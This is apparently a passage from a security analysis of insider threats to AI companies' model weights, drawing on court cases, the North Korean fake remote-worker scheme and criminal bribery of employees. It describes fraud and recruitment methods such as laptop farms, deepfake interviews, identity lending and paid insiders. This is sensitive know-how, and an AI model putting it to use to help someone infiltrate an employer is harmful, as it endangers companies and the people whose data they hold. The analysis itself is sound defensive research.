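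In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that it had conspired with former Apple staff to get into making AI devices faster. Apple says a rare bug let an engineer who had moved to OpenAI access confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks after he left, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). Apple says it found the bug while investigating internal messages. The complaint concerns product plans, but a similar bug at an AI company could let a former employee reach model weights. A former employee would also have less to lose than a current one, because the company could no longer fire them.

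### Engineers at TSMC

In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and two engineers who had still been working there. The former engineer had moved to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chip-making machines to TSMC. TSMC was preparing that year to mass-produce its new "2-nanometre" generation of chips.

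Prosecutors accuse him of asking his old colleagues for technical information so that his new employer could win more orders for its etching machines, which carve the circuits into a chip. The two engineers still at his old company allegedly gave him access to confidential documents about the 2-nanometre process, which he photographed. Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government was involved.

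TSMC noticed unusual access to files, investigated and reported the matter to prosecutors. This is the clearest success for monitoring in any of these cases, although prosecutors believe the requests began in 2023. They sought prison terms of 14 years for the former engineer and nine and seven years for the other two. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed its employee and found no evidence that the information had reached anyone outside.

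The alleged recruiter was a former colleague who knew which people had the information and had their trust. A stranger from a criminal group would first have to identify those people, who would be more likely to report the approach. AI researchers often move between companies, so many people outside a company know who inside it handles the weights.

Photographs work well for stealing a process recipe but are impractical for stealing model weights. A photograph of a screen might capture a few thousand numbers, so copying a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would take hundreds of millions of photographs.

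### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

The clearest example of a state recruiting staff at an American technology company involved two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Both joined through ordinary hiring in 2013, before Saudi officials took an interest in them.

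A senior aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, cultivated Abouammo in 2014. The aide gave him an expensive watch when they met in London, and Abouammo later received at least $300,000. Prosecutors say that an intermediary who ran a marketing business introduced Alzabarah to the same aide in Washington in May 2015, and that Alzabarah began looking up users' accounts within about a week.

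The Saudi government wanted to identify its critics, some of whom posted anonymously. Abouammo looked up the email address and phone number behind a prominent critic's account. Prosecutors accuse Alzabarah of looking into more than 6,000 accounts in about six months, including 33 that the Saudi police had already asked Twitter about. Neither man needed this information for his job, but Twitter's systems let both of them see it.

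Twitter seems to have learned about Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials, who The New York Times reported in 2018 had warned the company in late 2015 that he was growing close to Saudi agents. Managers confronted him that December, and he told them he had looked at the data out of curiosity. They put him on leave and had him escorted from the office. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day.

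Alzabarah has never stood trial and remains accused. The FBI interviewed Abouammo in 2018, after he had left Twitter, and he gave agents a fake invoice to explain one of the payments. His lawyers argued that he had only done his job of looking after important users, that the money was for later consulting work, and that the government had let the real culprit escape. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other offences, and acquitted him on several counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

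The known payments are within the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal group can spend on an operation, so a gang could have afforded them. But the Saudi official was also a powerful man whom an ambitious employee might want to please, and he could offer a safe country to go to afterwards. The data was also easy to take, because a phone number fits in a text message.

### Employees with control of cloud accounts

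In 2020 Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a network equipment maker that press reports identified as Ubiquiti. He managed the company's Amazon Web Services accounts and used them to copy gigabytes of confidential files. No one had asked him to do it. He then joined the team investigating the theft and, posing as an anonymous hacker, demanded nearly $2 million in bitcoin. When the company refused to pay, he published some of the files.

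A brief internet fault had exposed Sharp's home connection during the copying, and the FBI searched his house in March 2021. He then gave journalists false stories about the company's security, and its share price fell by about a fifth. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

Sharp, acting alone, stole ordinary company files and demanded a ransom for them, as a gang might do with a model. His job already gave him administrator access, so he didn't have to break in. His attempt also supports the earlier guess that demanding a ransom is easier than collecting one.

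The best-known prosecution connected with a cloud provider's staff is that of Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services engineer who took the personal data of more than 100 million people who had applied to the bank Capital One. A jury convicted her in 2022. She had left Amazon about three years before the theft and got in through a badly configured security setting on the bank's side. Her technical knowledge helped, but she did not use any access that Amazon had given her. Capital One learned of the theft when someone who had seen her posts about the data emailed the bank.

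### Planted, recruited or self-motivated

The table sorts the cases by the kind of insider each employee is, or is accused of being.

| Kind of insider | Case | Who was behind it | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | None | | | |
| Recruited | Abouammo, Twitter | A senior Saudi official | Investigation after the warning about Alzabarah | Convicted 2022 |
| Recruited, as alleged | Alzabarah, Twitter | The same official | Warning from intelligence agencies | Charged, in Saudi Arabia |
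| Recruited, as alleged | Two engineers, TSMC | A former colleague at a supplier | Unusual access to files | Charged 2025 |
| Self-motivated | Ding, Google | No one | Later uploads, then a public appearance | Convicted 2026 |
| Self-motivated | Sharp, Ubiquiti | No one | Traced to his home connection | Pleaded guilty 2023 |
| Self-motivated, as alleged | Li, xAI | xAI blamed OpenAI; judge dismissed that suit | Review of security logs | Civil suit |
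| Disputed | Former engineer, Apple | Apple blames OpenAI | Review of internal messages | Civil suit |
| Unresolved | Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi contacts alleged, direction not alleged | Staff found the recorder | Trial set for January 2027 |

No organised crime group appears in any of these cases, and none involves model weights. Gangs do pay employees in other industries, usually for customer records or access to payments, which are easier to sell than a chip design.

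The absence of a clear planted insider from these cases is harder to interpret. RAND's example from a technology company, Hanjuan Jin of Motorola, was not clearly planted. Customs officers at Chicago's main airport stopped her in 2007 with more than a thousand Motorola documents and a one-way ticket to Beijing. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, because the evidence did not prove that she meant to benefit the Chinese government. She had worked at Motorola for about nine years when she was stopped. The court record fits someone who turned against the company during her career at least as well as it fits someone a state had placed there.

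### What court cases cannot show

A theft reaches court only if someone notices it, reports it, can identify the thief and is willing to describe it in public. The most competent thieves probably go unnoticed. Several of these employees gave themselves away. Ding appeared on stage as the head of a rival company, Jin carried the papers through an airport, and Sharp used his home internet connection. A planted insider with professional training would be less likely to make such mistakes, so the empty row in the table is weak evidence against planting.

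Alzabarah allegedly looked up accounts for six months before Twitter acted. A similar delay would be worse for an AI company. Each lookup added to the harm to the Saudi government's critics, so stopping him late could still limit it. With model weights, the whole loss occurs in the first copy, so detecting the theft months later would only help the police.

Companies also settle matters privately. An employer that catches someone with its files may want them returned, a signed promise and no publicity. Google initially accepted Ding's word that he had deleted the files. xAI says it negotiated with Li for about two weeks before it sued. If he had disclosed every account, the case might never have become public. AI companies have extra reason to keep quiet, since customers, investors and governments would want to know what else had leaked.

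Prosecutors also choose what to charge. They can prove that a man hid a recorder more easily than they can prove why he did it, and a trial about foreign spying may force intelligence agencies to reveal how they got their information. They sometimes exaggerate too. Senior officials presented Alfozan's arrest as a matter of national security, but six weeks later a judge found no evidence of spying in the case before him. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran a programme aimed at Chinese economic espionage, which probably increased China's share of the known cases. The effect of such suspicion on foreign-born staff is a serious drawback of any vetting scheme.

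Court cases seldom include failed attempts, such as when an employee ignores a flattering message or a planted candidate fails an interview. Without a count of these failures, nobody can calculate how often an approach succeeds, or how many employees a state would have to try before one agreed.

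## Fake employees: the North Korean remote-worker scheme

North Korea's remote-worker scheme is the best documented case of an organisation placing its own people in ordinary jobs on a large scale. It also gives some idea of how often false applicants succeed, because investigators have followed a number of them through applications, interviews and offers. According to Conant and Tilley's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025), the North Korean government has for at least five years sent thousands of people to neighbouring countries to take remote jobs in richer countries under false identities. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) reports teams of these workers in China and about 40 other countries.

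The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of what the workers earn, and many of them do the jobs they were hired for. The main question for a company that holds model weights is whether someone hired this way could gain access to something worth more than a salary.

### How a fake worker gets and keeps a job

The worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Some steal one, and others pay a real person for the use of theirs. According to the Justice Department, one group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies between 2021 and October 2024.

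The worker also needs facilitators in the employer's country, who lend an identity, an address or a bank account. The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A facilitator there keeps it running while the worker controls it from abroad, so the connection looks local. A home or office that hosts laptops this way is called a laptop farm.

*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Nisos, a risk intelligence company, saw inside a laptop farm after a false applicant tried to join its staff in June 2025. Nisos sent the applicant a rigged laptop, whose camera showed a closet stacked with machines. The network had about 40 devices, about 20 of them in use, and served several invented people who worked for different employers at once.

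Facilitators now do more than look after laptops. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), an alert from 13 October, describes workers paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, take drug tests and submit fingerprints. The workers look for people who are short of money. According to SecurityWeek, three Americans who pleaded guilty in November 2025, one of them a serving soldier, had helped workers through employee screening, including drug tests.

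Different people can also do different parts of the job. Okta, the identity-management company that employs Conant and Tilley, thinks its most successful false applicants are "interview brokers", who get a job and pass it to someone else. Some workers then pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. Four different people may therefore appear in the documents, attend the interview, hold the laptop and write the code, and an employer that checks one of them learns little about the others.

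AI tools help with most of these steps. Okta tracked the services that facilitators signed in to, and found tools that test a CV against employers' screening software, fill in application forms, run mock interviews and translate messages. Some facilitators used platforms meant for recruiters, perhaps to advertise copies of real jobs and study the applications from honest candidates. Okta saw only the login pages, so it inferred how facilitators used the services. The evidence about interviews is more direct. Suspected North Korean applicants have used real-time deepfake video to put another face over their own, and Nisos concluded that its applicant was reading out answers from an AI tool.

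All this lets a small number of facilitators manage dozens of applicants, many of whom have weak English or modest programming skills. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a North Korean company that it accused of helping workers use AI to get hired (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

### How often it works

Conant and Tilley have the largest sample. They linked more than 130 identities operated by workers and facilitators to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025, or about 50 first interviews per identity. (A later Okta post gives 500 companies, which appears to be a typo for 5,000.) At most 10 per cent of the candidates went on to a follow-up interview, which is still some way short of an offer, and Conant and Tilley were less confident about their data on later rounds.

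In the case of John Allen Kurrle Jr., the scheme got as far as job offers. Kurrle, a 62-year-old from Virginia with a top secret security clearance, worked for a US defence contractor in the summer of 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026). In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He admitted letting others use his identity to apply for remote jobs and using a third person's identity without consent. He does not dispute that the scheme probably benefited North Korea, but says he did not know of the connection at the time. He is due to be sentenced on 28 January 2027.

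*Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports at least 88 job applications and nine offers, or about 10 per cent. The salaries were $120,000 to $190,000 a year, but the longest job lasted only about three weeks and paid $4,800.

Okta's 10 per cent is the share of first interviews that led to another interview, while Kurrle's is the share of applications that led to an offer, a far higher rate of success. His clearance probably explains much of the difference. Employers that need cleared staff have few people to choose from, and a check on Kurrle would have confirmed that he was a real person who held a clearance.

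Neither sample is representative. Kurrle's is a single case that prosecutors happened to uncover, and it involved an unusually attractive identity. Even if his 88 applications were a random sample, nine successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. Okta's sample contains only the identities it detected, and it may have missed the most convincing ones. Okta keeps some of its methods secret to avoid warning the workers, and it expects its data to be skewed towards American companies. Its sample also includes only people who reached an interview, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate per application.

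Prosecutions show that a single group can reach many employers. In October 2026 federal prosecutors in Ohio charged 14 people over a scheme that obtained jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and brought in about $3 million. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that two are Americans, ten were in China and two remain unnamed. The charges are still allegations. The Justice Department announced them together with FBI searches of more than 40 homes in Texas. It did not answer when Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, asked whether the Ohio case and the searches were linked.

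The FBI seized 187 laptops and remote-control devices in Texas. *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (North Texas e-News, 2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that each laptop potentially represented one company that had hired a North Korean worker. The number of companies is probably lower than 187, because that total includes devices that are not laptops.

Earlier cases were larger. The Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme* describes how Christina Chapman helped workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies in a scheme that generated over $17 million. That is about $57,000 per company, which gives a rough idea of how long the jobs lasted.

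| Case | Employers | Money earned | Average per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | More than 300 | More than $17 million | About $57,000 |
| Massachusetts indictment, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | About $50,000 |
| Ohio indictment, 2026 (alleged) | More than 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 |
| Prince, Florida | 64 | More than $900,000 | About $14,000 |

At the salaries in Kurrle's offers, the first three averages would equal about three to six months' pay, and the last would equal about one month's. Some workers may have earned less and stayed longer, and a few long jobs could account for much of the money. Still, the typical fake employee does not seem to stay for years.

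### Interviews at AI companies

Since mid-2023, Conant and Tilley have seen a marked rise in these workers' interviews at AI-focused organisations, which include both AI specialists and companies adding AI to existing products. They judge that the workers are applying opportunistically, because AI companies have been advertising many jobs, and are not moving effort away from other industries. They also warn that companies hiring in a hurry may screen applicants less carefully.

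The opportunistic explanation is plausible. Only about half of the organisations in Conant and Tilley's sample were technology companies, and the workers also sought jobs in healthcare, finance and government. The rise in AI interviews seemed to match the growth in demand for engineers. A campaign aimed at AI companies would probably show up as interviews growing faster than the supply of remote AI jobs, or as persistent attempts to get hired at a few companies. Conant and Tilley publish no figures that would let others check this.

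Okta later described two false applicants whose interviews leaned towards AI jobs. One of them, whom it calls EM, had hundreds of interviews in just over a year, including some with defence contractors and internet service providers. Okta is highly confident that a company, which it does not name, hired EM, because the company welcomed him on LinkedIn with an obviously AI-generated photograph. Okta picked these two applicants from a long list because they showed typical methods and some new ones, so their preference for AI jobs may not be typical.

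Many AI jobs also need not involve contact with weights, because they consist of building software that sends questions to another company's model. One of the jobs that workers won with Kurrle's identity was as a software engineer on a generative-AI project for part of the US military, at a company in Ventura, California. That job would have given access to military requirements and perhaps to sensitive data, but not necessarily to a model worth stealing.

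### From wages to theft and extortion

Salaries are still the main source of income, but some workers also steal. The clearest examples are two cryptocurrency thefts, for which prosecutors in Georgia have indicted four North Koreans who remain at large. The Justice Department says that one got a job at an Atlanta blockchain company in about December 2020, and another at a Serbian company in about May 2021. Both waited until their employers trusted them with projects that gave access to company funds. The man at the Serbian company allegedly took about $175,000 in February 2022, and the man in Atlanta about $740,000 the following month. Before the theft, the man at the Serbian company had recommended another applicant, also a North Korean using a false name, and the company hired him.

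The case closest to AI involves a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. According to the Massachusetts indictment, someone overseas used a company laptop between January and April 2024 to access technical files, including some under US controls on the export of military technology. AI companies should worry about this sort of theft, although the files were ordinary documents and may have been very small.

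The FBI says that workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most have to record their screens to show their managers what they did that day. The recordings may be meant only for supervision, but they contain whatever the worker looked at. At an AI company that could include source code, design documents and internal discussions, which could reveal a good deal of algorithmic insight. Screen recordings cannot capture a model's weights.

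Extortion usually follows dismissal, with fired workers threatening to publish company data unless the employer pays. In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans in a case that included extorting employers, according to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*. The FBI also reports threats of violence and visits to companies by paid facilitators to intimidate them. An AI company that discovers a fake employee therefore has to assume that the person kept copies of its data and may demand money.

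Governments increasingly treat the workers as a security threat. On 31 July 2026 the United States and ten allies issued a joint alert saying that the workers "pose an insider threat to companies" through data exfiltration and theft (quoted in The Straits Times, *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*, 2026). Six of the eleven governments had already issued their own warnings. The wider group of countries fits Okta's finding that 27 per cent of the organisations in its sample were outside the United States.

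The Texas searches followed in September and the Ohio charges in October, and then Australia and the United States imposed sanctions. The American sanctions covered the alleged leader of a team in Russia whose tasks included making sure that its workers met earnings targets. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI, expects the Texas operation to have a limited effect. Otto reports that North Korean hackers also pose as employers, including AI companies, to break into the networks of people looking for work. This could affect AI staff who are thinking of changing jobs, though it doesn't require an insider.

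### How employers caught them

Simple checks exposed several fake workers in these cases. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes the last three, which the security company Huntress investigated. In those three, the workers' link to North Korea is strongly suspected but has not been tested in court.

| Employer | What gave the worker away | Stage |
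|---|---|---|
| Nisos, 2025 | Described the local effects of a hurricane that the interviewers had invented | Interview |
| Company on the US military AI project, 2025 | Did not match Kurrle's age or appearance on a video call | Onboarding |
| Australian healthcare company, 2026 | Used services that hide a person's location; forged documents, including two similar passports | After hiring |
| Financial services company, 2026 | Attached a remote-control device to the work laptop | After hiring |
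| Employer of a sales and marketing worker, 2026 | Had the name and birth date of someone whose police photograph was online, but a different face | 13 days after starting |

Four of the five got through the hiring process. Hiring checks may catch more than one in five, because an employer that rejects a doubtful CV seldom tells anyone about it. The four employers could have made most of these discoveries before they sent out a laptop. The company on the military project made its video call to confirm that the new employee could legally work there only after it had paid for 32 hours of onboarding. It ended the employment before the worker had done anything on the military contract.

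A video identity check compares the person on the call with the person in the documents, so it fails when a real person lends their identity to someone else and appears for the check themselves. The Justice Department describes the case of Vong, a Maryland man who pleaded guilty to lending his credentials to someone in China. From March to July 2023, that person did software work for a Virginia company under Vong's name, and the US aviation regulator authorised Vong to receive an identity card for access to government buildings and systems. Checking Vong's documents more carefully would not have helped, because they were his own.

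The FBI therefore advises checking identity repeatedly throughout employment and combining several weak signs before acting. A passport requirement or live verification makes fraud harder but does not prevent it. The FBI also warns that aggressive measures carry an unusually high risk of harming honest people. Conant and Tilley point out that people who secretly hold several remote jobs can look much like North Korean workers, and employers may reject genuine applications from people whose identities those workers have stolen.

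For jobs with a lot of trust and access, Okta recommends checking identity documents and handing over laptops in person. This costs little compared with the value of a leading model. Companies that rely on contractors have a harder problem, because another firm does the checking. Okta found that many workers in the scheme sought short contracts through third parties, which it suspects check temporary staff less thoroughly than a direct employer would.

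### Whether the scheme could reach model weights

In its present form, the scheme is unlikely to get anyone near a frontier model's weights, mainly because it depends on winning jobs where the employee never has to turn up in person. If an AI company expects engineers with access to weights to work in an office at least part of the week, the attacker has to find a real person who can do the job in front of colleagues. A paid stand-in can take a drug test for the employee but could hardly pass as a machine learning engineer for a year.

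An attacker that does have such a person does not need laptop farms. It has a traditional planted insider, and the North Korean figures are little guide to how easily that person would be hired. Kurrle's offer rate of 10 per cent is twice the made-up 5 per cent chance of being hired that the earlier worked example gave a planted candidate, but his applications were for remote work, often at government contractors. A state whose graduates can apply openly, with real qualifications, might do better or worse than 10 per cent at an AI company, and the scheme provides no evidence of which is more likely.

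Fake workers may also not have enough time to reach a model's weights. The two alleged cryptocurrency thieves took about nine and fifteen months to steal from what seem to have been fairly small companies. A new remote employee would probably need longer at a company that restricts its weights to a few teams, and most fake workers appear to lose their jobs sooner. Earnings targets encourage them to hold many jobs at once rather than seek promotion in one. The cryptocurrency thefts show that some will give up a salary for a large enough prize, but stolen cryptocurrency is already money, while stolen weights need a buyer or a use.

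These workers are more likely to reach an AI company through a supplier than as one of its own researchers. Conant and Tilley found them applying in large numbers to outsourcing and IT companies, whose staff often work inside several clients' systems. Kapko reports that they favour contractor roles as the easiest way in. A contractor who maintains an AI company's internal software from home might never have permission to read the weights, but could learn which systems hold them and which employees have access. A contractor who administers servers would need fewer further steps to reach the weights. An AI company that vets its own researchers carefully but leaves the vetting of contractors to an agency is therefore guarding against the less likely route.

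Espionage could also become the scheme's main purpose. Conant and Tilley rate the remote workers as less skilled than North Korea's espionage and ransomware units, but see early signs that the government is using their access for more than earning wages. A unit that wanted information from a particular company could start with any workers already employed there or at one of its suppliers, without having to get someone hired first.

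A criminal group could copy parts of the scheme, though the FBI says that no other country has devoted national resources to employment fraud of this kind. Copying them would not be expensive, since the facilitators in the Massachusetts case received at least $696,000 for helping workers into more than 100 companies, or about $7,000 a company. RAND's low score for placement by criminal groups therefore looks too low for remote contract work. A gang would still have to find people who could do the work well enough to keep the job until it gave them access to the weights, whereas North Korea has thousands of trained workers to choose from.

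## How criminal groups get help from employees in other industries

Criminal groups that want inside help mostly offer money to people who already work at the target. Security companies now collect the adverts these groups post, and courts, employers and one journalist have described individual cases in which a gang approached an employee.

### Adverts for insiders

Criminals look for insiders on hacker forums and on messaging apps such as Telegram. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study in which Intel 471, a company that monitors these places, analysed 85 records. In 45 of them, someone was trying to recruit an insider. In another 15, someone claimed to have inside help or access, and 12 offered services that depended on an employee's privileges. The rest included offers of data, a guide to recruiting insiders and a complaint.

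Transport came up most often, in 19 leads, followed by technology with 17 and telecommunications with 15. The recruiters wanted transport staff who could find, hold or reroute shipments. At phone companies they wanted help with SIM swaps, in which an employee moves a customer's number to a criminal's SIM card so the criminal receives the customer's security codes. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, lists phone company staff among the most sought-after and best-paid insiders for this reason. It found a similar trade in social media staff who can reinstate banned accounts or approve fraudulent adverts, and the trade continues after companies fire the employees involved.

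Some recruiters pay for each action or for a single sale of data, and others offer a share of the proceeds. Brokers find employees for a fee, and ITPro reports that some recruiters pay referral bonuses. Because the recruiter and employee can't trust each other, they may use escrow, where a third party holds the money until the employee delivers. Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* gives a range of $3,000 to $15,000 for access or data, and lists cloud providers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges among the main targets.

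The numbers of adverts are small.

| Who counted | Period | Posts about insiders | Posts seeking an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 471 | 2025 | 41 | 19 |
| NordStellar | 12 months | Not counted | 25 |
| Flashpoint | October 2026 | 15 | 7 |

The figures come from Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins*, BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web* and Flashpoint's *Insider Threat Report*. They do not show a trend, because each company watches different forums and decides for itself which posts to include. Help Net Security notes that much of the recruiting moves to private channels, so the true number of offers is probably much higher. But an advert does not mean anyone accepted, and a person who claims to have an insider may be trying to cheat other criminals.

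In April 2026 someone auctioned administrator access to a company's systems and claimed to have an insider available around the clock to verify logins and watch for security alerts. A thief would need something close to this at a cloud provider. If the claim was true, the insider was more useful than a stolen password, which stops working when the company changes it.

### Offers to particular employees

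In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada whom he had met years earlier. He then flew to California and drove to Nevada. According to Fortune (2020), he spent several days with the employee, partly on tourist outings, trying to win him over. The plan was for the employee to install malware on Tesla's network so that Kriuchkov's gang could copy the company's data and threaten to publish it.

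The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* puts the promised payment at $1 million, due once the malware was installed. The Independent's *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021) gives $500,000. The gang hoped to extort $4 million, so the larger payment would have been a quarter of that.

The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. Kriuchkov drove overnight to Los Angeles after the FBI contacted him, and agents arrested him there on 22 August 2020. He pleaded guilty in March 2021, and in May a judge sentenced him to the nine months he had already served and ordered his deportation. According to Fortune's *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021), experts considered it highly unusual for a ransomware gang to recruit an insider.

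Attempts by criminal groups to recruit employees seem less unusual now. In *'You'll never need to work again'*, the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, describes a message he received in July 2025 from someone claiming to be a "reach out manager" for Medusa, a ransomware group that US authorities say has attacked more than 300 organisations. The stranger offered him 15 per cent of any ransom for access to his work computer. The offer soon rose to 25 per cent of a ransom that might reach tens of millions, with a deposit of half a bitcoin, then about $55,000, as a guarantee.

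Tidy consulted a senior editor and played along for three days. When he stalled, the gang flooded his phone with requests to approve a login to his BBC account, hoping he would accept one by mistake. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off his access to every system as a precaution. The gang apologised, repeated the offer and disappeared a few days later. It had chosen him because it wrongly assumed he had high-level access to the BBC's systems.

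The recruiter told Tidy that many employees said yes, and claimed past successes at a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Tidy's account does not confirm either deal, and the recruiter had good reason to exaggerate. The account does show that criminals can approach an employee quickly and with little risk. The Tesla plot took six weeks and a trip from Russia, while the BBC approach took a few days on a messaging app and exposed no one to arrest.

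In October 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike dismissed an insider after an internal investigation found that they had shared pictures of their screen. A group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted the pictures on Telegram the following month, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* reports that the hackers claimed to have paid the insider $25,000. CrowdStrike denied that the hackers had broken into its systems and passed the case to law enforcement. It has not said whether the insider was an employee or a contractor.

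### Bribery at Coinbase's support contractors

The most damaging of these cases involved low-paid staff. On 11 May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received an email from someone who had customers' account details and demanded money not to publish them. Coinbase (2025) told the US securities regulator that the sender appeared to have paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the information, which they could access because they needed it for their jobs. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency.

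The extortionists demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The incident affected more than 69,000 customers, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repairs and refunds.

TaskUs, an outsourcing company with a centre in Indore, India, employed some of the support workers. A lawsuit against TaskUs, described in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025), alleges that one agent began stealing data in September 2024 and worked with an accomplice to recruit colleagues. The plaintiffs say the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, and that the agent sometimes took 200 photographs in a day.

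At that rate the agent would have earned several years' wages, $40,000, in a day. Support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, or $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. The criminals may not have paid for every picture, or the plaintiffs may have the numbers wrong, but even one photograph at $200 would have earned the agent between a quarter and half of a month's pay.

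The plaintiffs and TaskUs also disagree about how far the bribery spread. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, and the plaintiffs say it did so because it could not tell who was involved. TaskUs says that it found only two employees who stole data, that the lawsuit has no merit, and that the criminals also recruited Coinbase's own staff and workers at other suppliers. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

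Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says the company detected the improper lookups while checking that staff opened records only when necessary. But by then the criminals had the data, and dismissing the agents could not get it back.

A technology worker in Brazil is accused of selling criminals the login that let them steal about $100 million in mid-2025. He worked for a company that connects banks to the central bank's payment system. Police said he received about 15,000 reais (less than $3,000). This case and the Coinbase case both began at suppliers, whose workers had valuable access but earned far less than the staff of the companies whose money or data was stolen.

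| Person approached | Offer or payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla employee, 2020 | $500,000 or $1 million, on success | Reported it; recruiter arrested |
| BBC reporter, 2025 | 25% of a ransom, with a $55,000 deposit | Reported it; gang gave up |
| CrowdStrike insider, 2025 | $25,000, according to the hackers | Shared screenshots; dismissed |
| Coinbase support agents, 2024–25 | $200 a photograph, as alleged | Data on more than 69,000 customers stolen |
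| Brazilian technology worker, 2025 | Less than $3,000, according to police | About $100 million stolen; worker arrested |

In these five cases, the people offered the most refused, and those who accepted were offered far less. This does not mean that larger bribes work worse, because a large offer suggests that the gang was after someone well paid, and the table, like the court cases, leaves out quiet refusals and undiscovered bribes.

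### Long-running corruption and threats

The Tesla and BBC gangs wanted a single break-in, but cocaine traffickers need help from port staff repeatedly, so they have reason to keep the same people working for them for years. A Europol report on European ports, summarised by HSToday, describes how traffickers corrupt port workers, shipping company staff, lorry firms and officials to get their containers through.

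Bribing so many people is expensive, and any of them could talk. Europol found that traffickers were therefore moving to a method that needs only one corrupt employee. A driver who collects a container has to give its reference code. A gang that buys the code from that employee can send its own driver, or get a team into the port to remove the drugs. These teams earn between 7 and 15 per cent of the value of the drugs.

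Technical skill can also reduce the number of insiders a gang needs. *Inside Job*, an investigation by the reporting network OCCRP, describes a Dutch hacker who worked for traffickers and charged hundreds of thousands of euros. A Dutch court found that he got into the network of a terminal in Antwerp after a bribed office clerk plugged in a USB stick carrying malicious software. The clerk needed no special knowledge of the terminal's systems. An ordinary office worker at an AI company might also be able to give a hacker a way into its network, even without permission to read the weights.

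Cocaine brings in enough money for traffickers to pay employees for their help. *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking* (Riehle, 2026) attributes the lucrative market to growing production in Latin America and rising demand in parts of Europe. Stolen weights would not bring a criminal group a comparable income, so a gang would probably have no reason to keep an AI employee on its payroll for years unless it also wanted something it could sell repeatedly.

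Gangs also use threats. Dockworkers in Antwerp and Rotterdam have described threats against themselves and their families after they refused to help or tried to stop. In the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004, armed men held the families of two bank officials hostage and made the officials help them take £26.5 million from the vault. The police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it.

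Neither good pay nor a clean record would have protected the two officials, and the same would be true of an engineer at an AI company. But kidnapping a family draws a huge police response, so the gang has to finish before anyone raises the alarm. The Belfast robbers loaded the cash into a van in one evening, but terabytes of data might take much longer to move, depending on how fast files can leave the company's systems.

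### Gangs that place their own people in jobs

Cases where a gang clearly sent its own person into a job are harder to find than bribery cases. Much of the public evidence is official warnings that do not name offenders.

In 2005 Callum McCarthy, chairman of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, said there was increasing evidence that organised criminals were placing their own people in financial firms to learn how to get around the controls. The following year police in Glasgow estimated that gangs had infiltrated about one in ten of the city's financial call centres. The gangs had planted some staff and pressured others who already worked there, and the estimate does not separate the two.

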